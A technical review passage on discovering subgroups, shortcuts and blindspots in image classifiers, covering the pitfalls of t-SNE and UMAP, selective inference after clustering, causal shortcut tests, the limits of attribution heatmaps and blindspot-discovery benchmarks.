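After a method produces groups, someone has to work out what they contain. *Deep-Learning-Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Holland, Kaye and colleagues, 2024) developed a procedure for this, using retinal scans of patients with a common eye disease that damages central vision. An encoder learned from 46,496 scans without medical labels, and k-means then sorted scans into 30 clusters.

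Two teams, each with a senior and a junior eye specialist, reviewed the clusters separately:

1. A team looked at ten random scans from a cluster, each from a different patient, with heatmaps of the regions typical of the cluster.
2. It named up to three features that most of the scans shared, or called the cluster mixed if it found none.
3. It then looked at ten new scans from the cluster and kept a description only if it also fitted most of these.
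4. The researchers accepted a description only if both teams had reached it independently.

Using different patients matters because several scans of one eye could form a group of their own. Testing the descriptions on new scans helps rule out those that fit only the first ten by chance.

The teams agreed on 27 of the 30 clusters. Of these, 23 showed signs of the disease and four reflected image or scan quality, such as scans that were off centre. The teams disagreed about the other three clusters or found no clear common feature. Sixteen of the disease clusters showed subtypes or combinations of signs that the established grading systems do not include. One cluster showed abnormalities at the surface of the retina in scans that graders had mostly labelled healthy.

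The vectors in this study came from an encoder that had not learned to diagnose, so the clusters do not show what a classifier relies on. The same review procedure would work for groups from a classifier.

### How to tell a subclass from a shortcut

A clustering method cannot distinguish a subclass from a shortcut, because both can produce a compact group with an unusual error rate. They differ in how the feature relates to the class, and the vectors do not contain that information. For example, a chest drain is a shortcut for recognising a pneumothorax because doctors insert the drain after they have made the diagnosis.

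Unlabelled subclasses and shortcuts also overlap. Any shortcut that appears in only part of a class divides the class into images with and without the shortcut. For example, pneumothorax cases without a chest drain lack the shortcut (the drain) and are also a medically important subclass.

To tell a subclass from a shortcut, it helps to ask whether the feature could appear without the class, and whether it would still be good evidence in a new setting. A drain can remain after the lung has recovered, and a source tag can appear on any photograph. The blue jays in "jay" are a subclass because every blue jay is a jay. The first question isn't enough on its own, because wheels appear on many things besides cars but are still a legitimate sign of a car. Someone who knows the subject has to decide which features the classifier should use.

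The next step is to test images outside the class, because comparing images within it cannot show whether the feature also raises the score of others. For the drains, this requires four sets of X-rays: with and without pneumothorax, each with and without a drain. If drains raise the score even without pneumothorax, the network probably uses them as a shortcut. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) builds test sets with equal numbers of each kind, so that a network can't do well by detecting drains.

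Such a test set needs labels for the suspected feature. For one of the study's two collections, most of these labels came from a drain classifier with an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images. To limit mistakes, the researchers discarded X-rays for which the classifier's prediction was uncertain.

### When rebalancing helps or harms

Rebalancing gives rare groups more influence in training, either by showing their images more often or through worst-group training. It works best when a group does badly mainly because it is rare. Sohoni and colleagues proved that, in some cases, a simple classifier mislabels almost every image of a rare subclass after ordinary training but labels almost every one correctly after worst-group training.

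This can help even when the groups are inaccurate. *SAGE* (2026) expands rare clusters of CLIP representations with generated images. On MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs in different surroundings, its clusters matched the known shortcuts only loosely, but accuracy on the worst group still improved.

Rebalancing helps much less when the images are hard to classify for other reasons, as with the biopsied skin lesions. It can also do harm in several situations:

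- **The group has wrong labels.** Tigers labelled "tiger cat" may have a high loss because the network recognises them as tigers. Worst-group training would then push the network harder to learn the wrong label.
- **The group is very small.** A network may memorise a few repeated images instead of learning a better rule. Delzer and Bender also warn that the validation set may contain too few such images to choose settings reliably.
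- **Other groups matter more.** Extra weight on one subset can lower accuracy on the rest, which may be a bad trade if the subset is harmless variety.
- **The shortcut has close relatives.** Patients with a drain may also have broken ribs or air under the skin, so balancing the drains alone could leave the network with other shortcuts.

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that the effect of balancing depends on what causes what in the data. Balancing often does not remove only the unwanted link between a feature and the label, and it can interfere with other corrections. One should therefore work out why the feature goes with the label before balancing the data.

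Labelling the subclass is another option. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial chest X-ray system trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for simple pneumothorax was 0.981, and it did not do meaningfully worse on patients without a drain. Several of the researchers worked for the company that made the system, and the test images came from the same population as the training images. The study did not compare the system with an otherwise identical one trained without the extra labels, so it cannot show that the labels were the reason for these results.

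## Groups that the projection creates, merges or distorts

People usually find the groups within a class by looking at a t-SNE or UMAP projection. Both methods aim to preserve each point's neighbours, so the sizes of groups and the distances between them can differ greatly from those in the original space.

### What the objectives leave out

t-SNE fits each image's width σ to the chosen perplexity. If the images in one group lie ten times as far apart as those in another, their widths are also about ten times as large, and the neighbour probabilities come out the same. t-SNE then draws both groups at about the same size, so a set of near-identical product photographs can look as varied as the rest of its class.

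Long distances also have little effect on the projection. With a width of 1, an image 6 units away has a weight of about 0.00000002 before normalisation, and an image 12 units away has an even smaller one. Both weights are practically zero, so the algorithm gets almost no information about which image is farther away. The relative positions of two distant groups therefore depend largely on where their points started.

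UMAP subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour before it computes a link's weight, so adding the same amount to every distance would not change the weights.

These properties can produce gaps where the data has none. In *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* (Irizarry, 2024), UMAP split 100 random points from a single three-dimensional normal distribution into separate groups, and new samples from the same distribution gave different maps. In genetic data from people with varying mixtures of European and West African ancestry, UMAP drew two clusters, while PCA showed a continuous spread between the two ancestral populations.

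### Theorems about t-SNE maps

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE map cannot reveal how well separated the original groups are. Suppose a dataset is divided into groups of at least two points and has a positive silhouette score, a measure of separation. For any smaller positive score, another dataset has that score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. A possible map is any arrangement at which the algorithm can come to rest. The theorem allows *n* points to occupy up to *n* − 1 dimensions.

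The proof adds a constant *C* to every squared distance. In the formula for the neighbour probabilities, this multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ²), which cancels. Suppose a class has two equal groups, with all images in the same group 1 unit apart and all images in different groups 1.73 units apart. Adding 100 to every squared distance has this effect:

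| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance within a group | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance between groups | 3 | 103 |
| Distance within a group | 1.00 | 10.05 |
| Distance between groups | 1.73 | 10.15 |
| Silhouette score | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Possible t-SNE maps | | the same as before |

Image classes can usually meet the requirement on the number of dimensions. A class of 1,300 images needs at most 1,299, and the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048. If PCA is applied to the vectors first, the maps are no longer identical, but in Bergam and colleagues' experiments, datasets with very different silhouette scores still produced similar maps.

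This theorem concerns the strength of a grouping, not its existence, since the second dataset above still contains two groups. A more worrying theorem shows that, for any two possible t-SNE maps, there are two datasets that produce them and whose matching squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Bergam and colleagues drew very different maps of 200 almost equidistant points after changing the distances by at most 1%. They chose these changes deliberately, so ordinary noise need not have such a large effect. But the maps are least stable when distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data.

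t-SNE also limits how extreme an outlier can appear, which matters here because a wrongly labelled or otherwise atypical image may stand alone. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by dividing the gap between it and the other points by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). On any t-SNE map with many points, this ratio is at most about 3.27, even if it is 1,000 in the original data. This is because an image's neighbour probabilities always add up to one, so even a remote image stays tied to some of the others.

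In practice the ratio rarely exceeded 0.2. In a sample of 5,050 financial data points, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. The theorems don't cover UMAP, but it also hid outliers in the experiments, often placing them deep inside clusters when t-SNE left them at the edge. Measuring distances between the original vectors is therefore a safer way to find isolated atypical images.

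### How often people misread maps

*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) covers 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The most common way of reading a map was to compare several clusters, which researchers did in 65% of the papers. Only 7% of the papers discussed outliers.

Cashman and colleagues call misinterpretation common but give no percentage. Typical mistakes were treating distances between clusters as meaningful on maps that don't preserve them, and using PCA to look for clusters, which it does poorly. Papers often omitted settings such as perplexity, so readers could not tell whether someone had picked the map that best fitted a hypothesis.

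Specialists in data visualisation make similar mistakes. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers for *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection. They consider t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding clusters, neighbours and outliers, but not for comparing distances or densities. Bergam and colleagues' results conflict with this view on outliers. The two groups may partly be describing different tasks, since Jeon and colleagues count deciding whether a point belongs to a nearby cluster as part of finding outliers, and that doesn't require the map to show how extreme the point is.

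### Testing groups on the data that defined them

Cashman and colleagues also found papers that ran statistical tests on projected data. A related mistake, which statisticians call double dipping, is to cluster images and then use the same images to test whether the clusters differ. Clustering puts similar images together, so the groups will differ even if the class has no real divisions.

Suppose we draw 1,000 measurements from a single bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and split them at their average. The averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6. An ordinary test, which assumes the groups were fixed in advance, would put this difference at 25 standard errors, which would count as overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

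New data alone doesn't solve the problem. If we draw another 1,000 measurements and assign each to the half where it falls, the averages again differ by 1.6. Gao, Bien and Witten showed this in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2020) with 100 points from one bell curve. The ordinary test gave far too many false positives, both on the clustered points and on held-out points they had assigned to the clusters.

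Their remedy is a p-value that takes the clustering into account:

p = P(difference between group averages ≥ observed difference | the clustering returns these groups)

Gao and colleagues compute the probability by assuming that the true averages are equal. They slide the two groups together or apart along the line between their averages, keep everything else fixed, and record the distances at which the clustering still returns the same groups. In one example, the averages were 4 units apart, and the clustering found the same groups at any distance of at least 2.8. The test therefore measures how unusual a distance of 4 is among distances of 2.8 or more.

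*Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) extends this approach to several groups at once, which helps when the user has deliberately chosen a large *k*. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) tests one feature at a time.

Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces*, adapted the one-feature test to groups found in a neural network's representation. On artificial data without clusters, the ordinary test exceeded its intended 5% false positive rate in every setting, while the adapted test did not. But the network must be trained on other data, so the method can't be used on a classifier's own training images. It also tests for differences in the network's input, which for a photograph would be single pixel values.

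A small p-value from these tests indicates that the groups have different true averages. It doesn't prove that there is a gap between them, because the averages would also differ if the clustering cut a smoothly varying class in the middle.

### When real groups vanish

A map can also hide groups that exist. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two Gaussian distributions in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE drew as two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the points, the clusters disappeared from the map. In high dimensions, points lie much closer to the centre of a cloud than to each other, so the added point became the nearest neighbour of most others and linked the two groups. The PCA map barely changed. A single added point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could considerably change the shapes of UMAP's clusters.

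van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, locate the cause of a missing group by examining the links between neighbours before the algorithm draws the map. If some images have subclass labels, one can compute two numbers for each image:

precision = weight of links to images with the same label / weight of all links

recall = number of linked images with the same label / number of other images with that label

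If precision is low, the links already mix the groups, and a map based on those links can't be expected to separate the groups. If precision and recall are both high but the group is missing from the map, the drawing step caused the problem. For a subclass of ten photographs and 30 equally weighted neighbours per image, precision is at most 9/30, even if recall is 100%. The method needs labels, so it can help diagnose why a known subclass is missing but can't discover an unknown one.

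### The case for using maps

Despite these faults, t-SNE and UMAP are better than PCA at showing clusters. Jeon and colleagues cite a user study in which both worked best for this task. Bergam and colleagues review earlier proofs that t-SNE separates round groups on the map if they are far enough apart in the data. Irizarry considers UMAP useful for exploration and shows that it separates handwritten digits in a way that is hard or impossible to match with a linear projection.

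Cancelling a constant in the squared distances can even help. If each image has its own random noise in a direction perpendicular to all the others, the noise adds about the same amount to every squared distance. t-SNE ignores this amount, so it can show groups that the noise would otherwise obscure. The t-SNE maps of the merged CIFAR-10 classes showed real groups, since k-means on the maps recovered kinds of object that the labels did not record.

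A map is therefore a reasonable way to propose groups, as long as the decision to keep them rests on other evidence. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) similarly warns users to validate by experiment what they see on a UMAP map.

### Numerical checks

Trustworthiness measures how many false neighbours a map creates. For each image *i*, take its *k* nearest neighbours on the map and pick out those that are not among its *k* nearest in the original space. Let r(i,j) be the original rank of such a false neighbour *j*, where the closest image has rank 1. For *n* images,

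trustworthiness = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i,j) − k)

Continuity uses the same formula for neighbours that the map has lost, with their ranks on the map in place of r(i,j). A value of 1 means the map has kept all neighbourhoods of size *k*. Van der Hoorn and colleagues point out that such scores depend on the choice of *k* and are hard to interpret for a single map. The scores also can't detect exaggerated gaps, because adding a constant to every squared distance leaves all the ranks unchanged. Both datasets in the table above would therefore get the same scores.

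Computing the silhouette score from the original vectors avoids relying on distances on the map. But a low score does not rule out real groups, because noise in many dimensions lowers it. For example, two round Gaussian clusters with centres eight standard deviations apart hardly overlap, yet their score is about 0.78 in two dimensions and 0.22 in 50. Comparing the score with that of similar data without groups helps to interpret it.

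To find out, one can simulate structureless data. Draw as many random vectors as there are images from a single bell curve with the same average and covariance as the class, then project and cluster them in exactly the same way. After repeating this many times, compute

p = (1 + number of simulations that score at least as high as the real data) / (1 + number of simulations)

This comparison can produce false positives and miss real groups. Activations are often skewed, so a class without groups may still score higher than data simulated from a bell curve. A real split increases the covariance, which spreads out the simulated data and can make the real groups harder to distinguish from it.

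*DRtool* (Lin and Fukuyama, 2025) offers a related test for two selected groups. The test connects all the points with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counts the links that cross between the groups. Few crossings suggest a real gap. The test compares the count with simulations of a single cluster of similar spread.

In a set of 1,500 handwritten digits, k-means split the ones into upright and slanted strokes. The test counted 7 crossings, compared with an average of 11 for a single cluster (p = 0.06), and other plots showed that the slant changed gradually. The test also missed real differences. Two groups of immune cells with different proteins had a p-value of 0.87 in a sample that included 242 of these cells, and the p-value fell below 0.01 only in a much larger sample. A class of 1,300 images may therefore be too small for this test to confirm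 a real subclass.

Another check is to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds, perplexities or numbers of neighbours. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings by counting pairs of images. Let *A* be the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, *B* the number for the second, *S* the number that both put together, and *N* the number of all pairs:

E = A × B / N

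ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E)

*E* is the agreement expected by chance. The ARI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. However, artefacts can also be repeatable. k-means may cut a long, continuous cloud in the same place every time, and starting t-SNE from PCA coordinates can make maps with different seeds look almost the same. Large groups also dominate the ARI, so it may hardly change if a group of ten images disappears.

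Resampling addresses this weakness by following each group separately. Repeat the analysis on random subsets, such as 80% of the images, and find the new group that best matches the old one:

overlap = images in both groups / images in either group

The count should include only images in the current subset. Sampling without replacement is better, because duplicate images have a distance of zero and can form false groups. A stable overlap doesn't prove a gap, for the same reason that a high ARI doesn't.

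To check whether a grouping carries over to new data, one can take images that the classifier did not train on, cluster them separately, assign each to the nearest existing group, and compare the two groupings with the ARI. Assigning the new images to the existing groups and testing for a difference is not enough, as Gao and colleagues showed. A continuous cloud can also pass the ARI comparison, and a real group may fail it if the group is rare among the new images or if the network represents training images differently from new ones.

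### A split that fails

Suppose the vectors for 1,000 images of a class come from a single spherical normal distribution in 50 dimensions, so the class has no groups. A t-SNE map still shows two separate clusters of 500 images each, with a silhouette of 0.7 on the map, and the split passes through the middle of the original distribution. The results for the map and for the repetitions and simulations below are invented, and the scores follow from the formulas.

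| Check | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, k = 10 | 7 of 10 map neighbours are false, with an average original rank of 150 | 0.90 |
| Silhouette in 50 dimensions | Average distances within and between the groups differ by about 1% | 0.01 |
| Second random seed | 300 images of each old group stay together, and 200 move to the other group | ARI 0.04 |
| Random 80% of the images | 240 of 400 images match in each group | overlap 0.43 |
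| Structureless data | 40 of 99 simulated maps have a silhouette of at least 0.7 | p = 0.41 |
| New images, clustered separately | 270 of 500 match in each group | ARI 0.01 |

The ARI for the second seed shows why a correction for chance matters. Each grouping puts 249,500 of the 499,500 pairs together, and both put the same 129,500 pairs together. Chance would give about 124,625. Although 60% of the images kept their group, the ARI is only 0.04 (4,875/124,875). If 95% had kept it, the ARI would be 0.81.

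Trustworthiness, at 0.90, is the only score that looks good, even though most of the map neighbours are false. Their average rank of 150 is fairly close among 999 other images, so the penalty is small. A random arrangement of the points would score about 0.5, so 0.90 is less impressive than it seems.

These results give no reason to relabel one of the islands or give it extra weight in training. The images may still differ gradually in some feature, and sorting them along a PCA direction would be a better way to look for it.

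## Testing whether a group relies on a different feature

A group can reappear in every rerun and still reflect a feature the network ignores, like the snow in the invented horse photographs. To test whether the network relies on a feature, someone has to change that feature, or find images in which it varies independently of the class, and measure how the score changes.

The claim has two parts: that the group's images depend on the suspected feature, and that they don't depend on what the rest of the class depends on. Testing both parts means changing two features in two sets of images. In the invented horse classifier, the "horse" score would fall by these amounts:

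| | Shape photos | Tag photos |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the tag | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Erase the animal | 4.0 | 0.2 |

If erasing the animal also greatly lowered the tag photos' score, the network would be using both features in those photos, and the tag would only be an additional cue.

### Four causal tests

The most direct test is to remove the feature from the group's images and measure how far the class score falls. If erasing an equally large area elsewhere lowers the score at least as much, that is evidence against the group relying on the feature. The main source of error is the fill, because a grey box or blurred patch is a new pattern that may itself lower the score. If the feature overlaps the object, removing it also damages the object. A small drop doesn't rule out reliance on the feature, because an image may contain two cues that are each enough for the network to recognise the class.

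Researchers can also break the link between feature and label across a whole test set. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. The AUC was 0.92 on test photographs watermarked in the same proportions and 0.86 on photographs without watermarks. It was only 0.79 when half of each class had watermarks, because a watermark on a cat pushes the network towards the wrong answer. Networks trained with watermarks on half of each class scored 0.89 on all three test sets.

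A second test inserts the feature into images of other classes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the horse tag. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned this into a number for a class *j*:

spurious score = P(answer is j after insertion | answer was another class before)

Suppose a network that estimates bone age from X-rays puts 1,000 images in classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding a hospital tag to those images moves 900 of them into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues treat a network as dependent on a shortcut if the score is above 0.85, and as clean if the score stays below 0.1 for every class and every shortcut they tested.

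A score near zero counts against the hypothesis, and so does a high score if an unrelated patch of the same size changes the top prediction on just as many images. Inserting the feature can add sharp edges, put the feature in an unnatural place or cover part of the original object. The score also misses weaker effects, because a feature may raise a class's logit without changing the top prediction, or help only when the real object is present, so it makes sense to record the change in the logit as well.

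The third test uses real photographs that show the feature without the class object, as Spurious ImageNet does. If these photographs score no higher for the class than other photographs without the object, that is evidence against the hypothesis. This test avoids editing artefacts, but real photographs differ in many ways. A picture of a bird feeder usually also shows a garden, so the comparison set should include gardens without feeders. Choosing photographs because the network misclassified them would also exaggerate the effect.

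The fourth test silences an internal direction, for example by setting every image's position along it to the class average. If the score falls no further than after silencing random directions with similar variance, the network probably doesn't need that direction. If the score falls equally across the whole class, the direction doesn't explain what distinguishes the group. Silencing can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes, and one direction can carry several visual features. The test shows that later layers use the direction but not what it represents, so researchers also have to check that editing the visible feature changes an image's position along the direction.

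### Features that a network uses without learning the class from them

A positive result still doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a small example with two inputs:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose a model must recover a signal *s* from two inputs, x₁ = *s* + *d* and x₂ = *d*, where *d* is an unrelated disturbance. The model can compute *s* as x₁ − x₂. If *s* is 3 and *d* is 5, the inputs are 8 and 5 and the output is 3. Setting x₂ to zero changes the output to 8, so a removal test correctly shows that the model uses x₂. Yet x₂ alone contains no information about *s*. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

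A watermark that covers part of an animal could be a suppressor if the network uses the watermark's visible shape to compensate for it. Clark and colleagues warn against "correcting" a network that does this, because it may do no harm. Their networks trained with evenly spread watermarks did just as well on photographs without watermarks. After showing that a network uses a feature, one should therefore check whether the feature goes with the label in the training data. This check is also incomplete. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that a feature's own association with the label is not enough to measure its importance, since taking other features into account can change that association.

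### Whether attributions can serve as proof

Attributions take less work than causal tests because they need no edited images, and both SpRAy and PCX use them to form groups. But attributions have the same problem with suppressors. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), when LRP and gradient-based methods are applied to a linear model, the importance they assign reduces to the weights. In the example above, the weights are 1 and −1, so both inputs look equally important.

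Clark and colleagues tested whether heatmaps reflect what a network has learned. They applied five attribution methods, including two variants of LRP, to their cat and dog networks. They then divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. If heatmaps did reflect what the networks had learned, this ratio should have been much higher for networks that had learned to use the watermark.

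Instead, the ratio was about 2 when the test photograph had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, regardless of how the network was trained. When networks trained with informative watermarks were compared with those trained with evenly spread ones, the presence of a watermark in the test photograph explained 61–70% of the variation in the ratio, while the type of training explained 2–3%. The watermark's measured importance was highest in networks trained without any watermarks.

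A simple edge filter, which uses no neural network, also highlighted the watermark. When the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels rather than bright ones had high values, the networks classified the photographs about as well as before. But LRP's ε-rule now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. A second experiment varied the brightness of whole images, and the importance that four of the five methods gave to brightness varied with the test image.

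Heatmaps that highlight the same watermark can therefore form a clear group even if the watermark has little effect on the network's answers. However, the experiment was limited to one common type of network and default settings. It also discarded the sign of the attributions, so the ratio could not show whether a watermark raised or lowered the score for "dog". Some of the importance may also be genuine, since the AUC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test photographs had one.

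Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone who doesn't know which shortcut to look for. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, and compared the resulting networks with networks trained without these features. Their similarity measure is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 for unrelated images. The table shows the range of this measure across four attribution methods for the tag on hand X-rays.

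| Heatmaps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 |
| Clean network on tagged images, and the same ideal heatmap | 0.46–0.61 |
| Shortcut network and clean network, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 |

The heatmaps marked the tag in networks that used it, but also to a considerable extent in networks that did not. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

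In a further experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. People who had not been told about possible shortcuts gave networks that relied on shortcuts a median rating of 3 with any of three types of explanation, and 4 without one. Among people who had been told, only users of TCAV clearly rejected these networks, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, so it cannot help with a shortcut nobody has thought of.

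### The defenders' reply

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain information about whether a network relies on an artefact, even if people can't see it. For each of three planted artefacts, they trained 100 networks that depended on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a separate classifier to identify the kind of network from a single explanation, and tested it on networks it had not seen.

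With heatmaps, this classifier was right 72–83% of the time on simple flat shapes and 99–100% on rendered three-dimensional ones, compared with 50% for guessing. On the three-dimensional shapes, it was almost always right even when the image came from another class and lacked the artefact. Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy version of the comparison on images without the artefact, perfect heatmaps scored 0.991 and pure noise 0.996.

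However, the classifier learned from 140 networks whose dependence on the artefact was known. Someone with a single network and an unknown shortcut has no such examples, so the result shows that the information exists but not how to extract it without them.

Other defenders cite past successes. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) says that detecting shortcuts by attribution is well established and that removing them is the open problem. Delzer and Bender note that audits using explanations have repeatedly uncovered hidden faults in accurate models. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports more mixed results from tests with people. Attributions helped participants detect biases and identify unfamiliar strategies, but not understand a model's failures. One suggested reason is that a heatmap shows where the network responds but not what it responds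 to there.

An attribution method's explanations also depend on its settings. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, 2023) describes how to tune these methods to improve their explanations. Clark and colleagues deliberately did not do this, arguing that tuning usually needs annotations of the right regions, which are missing when the shortcut is unknown. BIFOLD's *benchmarking neural network explanations* reports that LRP was among the best of eleven methods on questions about artificial scenes, where the right regions are known. However, BIFOLD is the Berlin institute where researchers developed LRP, and a good ranking does not show whether a heatmap can serve as proof.

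The successful audits often followed heatmaps with a further test. Lapuschkin and colleagues used attributions to find the horse tag and the aeroplane border, then confirmed both by editing photographs. This supports using attributions to propose features, which still need to be tested.

### Planted blindspots

A grouping method is hard to judge on an ordinary network because nobody has a complete list of the groups it should find. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem for one kind of group, the blindspot, in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. A blindspot is a set of images that share a recognisable feature and on which a classifier does much worse than on other images.

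The SpotCheck test uses computer-drawn images of squares, circles, rectangles and text that vary in size, colour, texture and background. A network must report whether an image contains a square. To plant a blindspot, the researchers choose a combination of features and mislabel every training image that has it. The trained networks were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them, so the researchers had a complete list of the networks' blindspots.

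Plumb and colleagues generated 100 configurations with one to three blindspots each. They measured success in terms of precision:

precision = images in both the group and the blindspot / images in the group

A group belongs to a blindspot if its precision is at least 0.8. A method has found a blindspot if the groups that belong to it together cover at least 80% of its images. This gives two rates:

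discovery rate = blindspots found / all blindspots

false discovery rate = groups that belong to no blindspot / groups returned

If a method puts 30 images from each of two blindspots into one group, the group's precision is 0.5 for each blindspot, so it does not count as belonging to either. Such mergers explained a large share of the failures of all the methods tested.

The researchers also introduced a method of their own, PlaneSpot, which handles each class separately:

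1. Record the penultimate activations of images that the network did not train on.
2. Reduce them to two dimensions with scvis, which combines the objective of t-SNE with an autoencoder, and rescale both coordinates to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Add the network's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a chosen weight, as a third coordinate.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture, choosing the number of groups with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra groups.
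5. Rank the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors.

They compared PlaneSpot with three earlier methods. Spotlight searches the classifier's own representation without reducing its dimensionality, Barlow applies a decision tree to features from an adversarially robust network, and Domino clusters CLIP representations. The last column of the table comes from a check on MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

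| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The false discovery rates leave out configurations in which a method found no blindspot at all, which may flatter Barlow in particular.

In the MS-COCO experiments, networks learned tasks such as detecting animals in photographs, and the planted blindspots were sets such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". The table covers only the 65 of 90 configurations in which the networks learned all the intended blindspots. Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds from 0.8 to 0.5, but the best method found fewer than half of the blindspots. They could not compute false discovery rates, because a network trained on real photographs may have other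 blindspots that nobody planted.

All methods did worse when a network had more blindspots, and most did worse when a blindspot was more specific. PlaneSpot's results show that clustering on a two-dimensional map can work even though such maps distort the data, at least when confidence is added as an extra coordinate. But on maps of several well-known datasets, the researchers saw that many known blindspots appeared as small or oddly shaped clusters, which a standard clustering method would probably miss.

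### Clustering by training influence

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group images by which training examples affected their predictions. The influence of a training image *z′* on a test image *z* estimates how much the loss on *z* would change if one retrained the network without *z′*:

influence(z′, z) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and *H* is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A vector listing the influence of every training image would be very long, so the InfEmbed method computes about 100 numbers per image, chosen so that the dot product of two images' vectors approximates the influence of one on the other. It then groups the test images with k-means.

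Wang and colleagues repeated SpotCheck with a subset of its features. InfEmbed had a higher discovery rate than PlaneSpot (0.91 compared with 0.85), but also a higher false discovery rate (0.15 compared with 0.07). The improvement in discovery rate is not clear, because the stated uncertainty of InfEmbed's rate is 0.09, which is larger than the difference between the two methods. These results are not directly comparable with those of Plumb and colleagues.

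The method can point to training images that caused an error. In a further test, the researchers added a tag, stripes or a blurred background to all the training X-rays of one age group and left the test images unchanged. For each of these signals, including the blur that heatmaps had failed to reveal, the worst group consisted of test images from the affected class. About 80% of the most harmful training images contained the signal. However, every training image of that class contained it, so the user cannot tell from the harmful images alone whether the signal or something else about the class was responsible.

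### Finding errors and finding different reasons

Blindspot methods search for groups with many errors, but a network can also classify two groups equally well using different features. It does this with the tag photos and shape photos in the original horse example, so they contain no blindspot.

InfEmbed's formula makes the difference visible. If one considers only the last layer and ignores *H*, the similarity of two images is

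[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × (x · x′)

where *y* is the correct answer written as ones and zeros, *p* holds the predicted probabilities and *x* is the penultimate representation. With two classes, two photographs that the network gets right with 95% probability have a first factor of 0.005. For two photographs to which it gives the correct class only 27%, the factor is about 1.07, more than 200 times as large. Confidently correct images therefore lie close together near zero, whatever features the network used.

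Wang and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that clustering heatmaps, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, aims to explain a model's behaviour and is not guaranteed to produce a group with many errors. A high score on SpotCheck is therefore weak evidence that a method would find the tag photos. The coloured digits that Anders and colleagues used to evaluate SpRAy provide a more relevant test, because the network could classify the planted group correctly by a different feature.

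### From a group to a correct description

To test a group, someone must first describe what its images share. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, studied how often people get this right. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise objects in MS-COCO, without planting any errors, and chose five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, they took the top four groups from Domino, the top four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of misclassified images, giving 60 groups in total.

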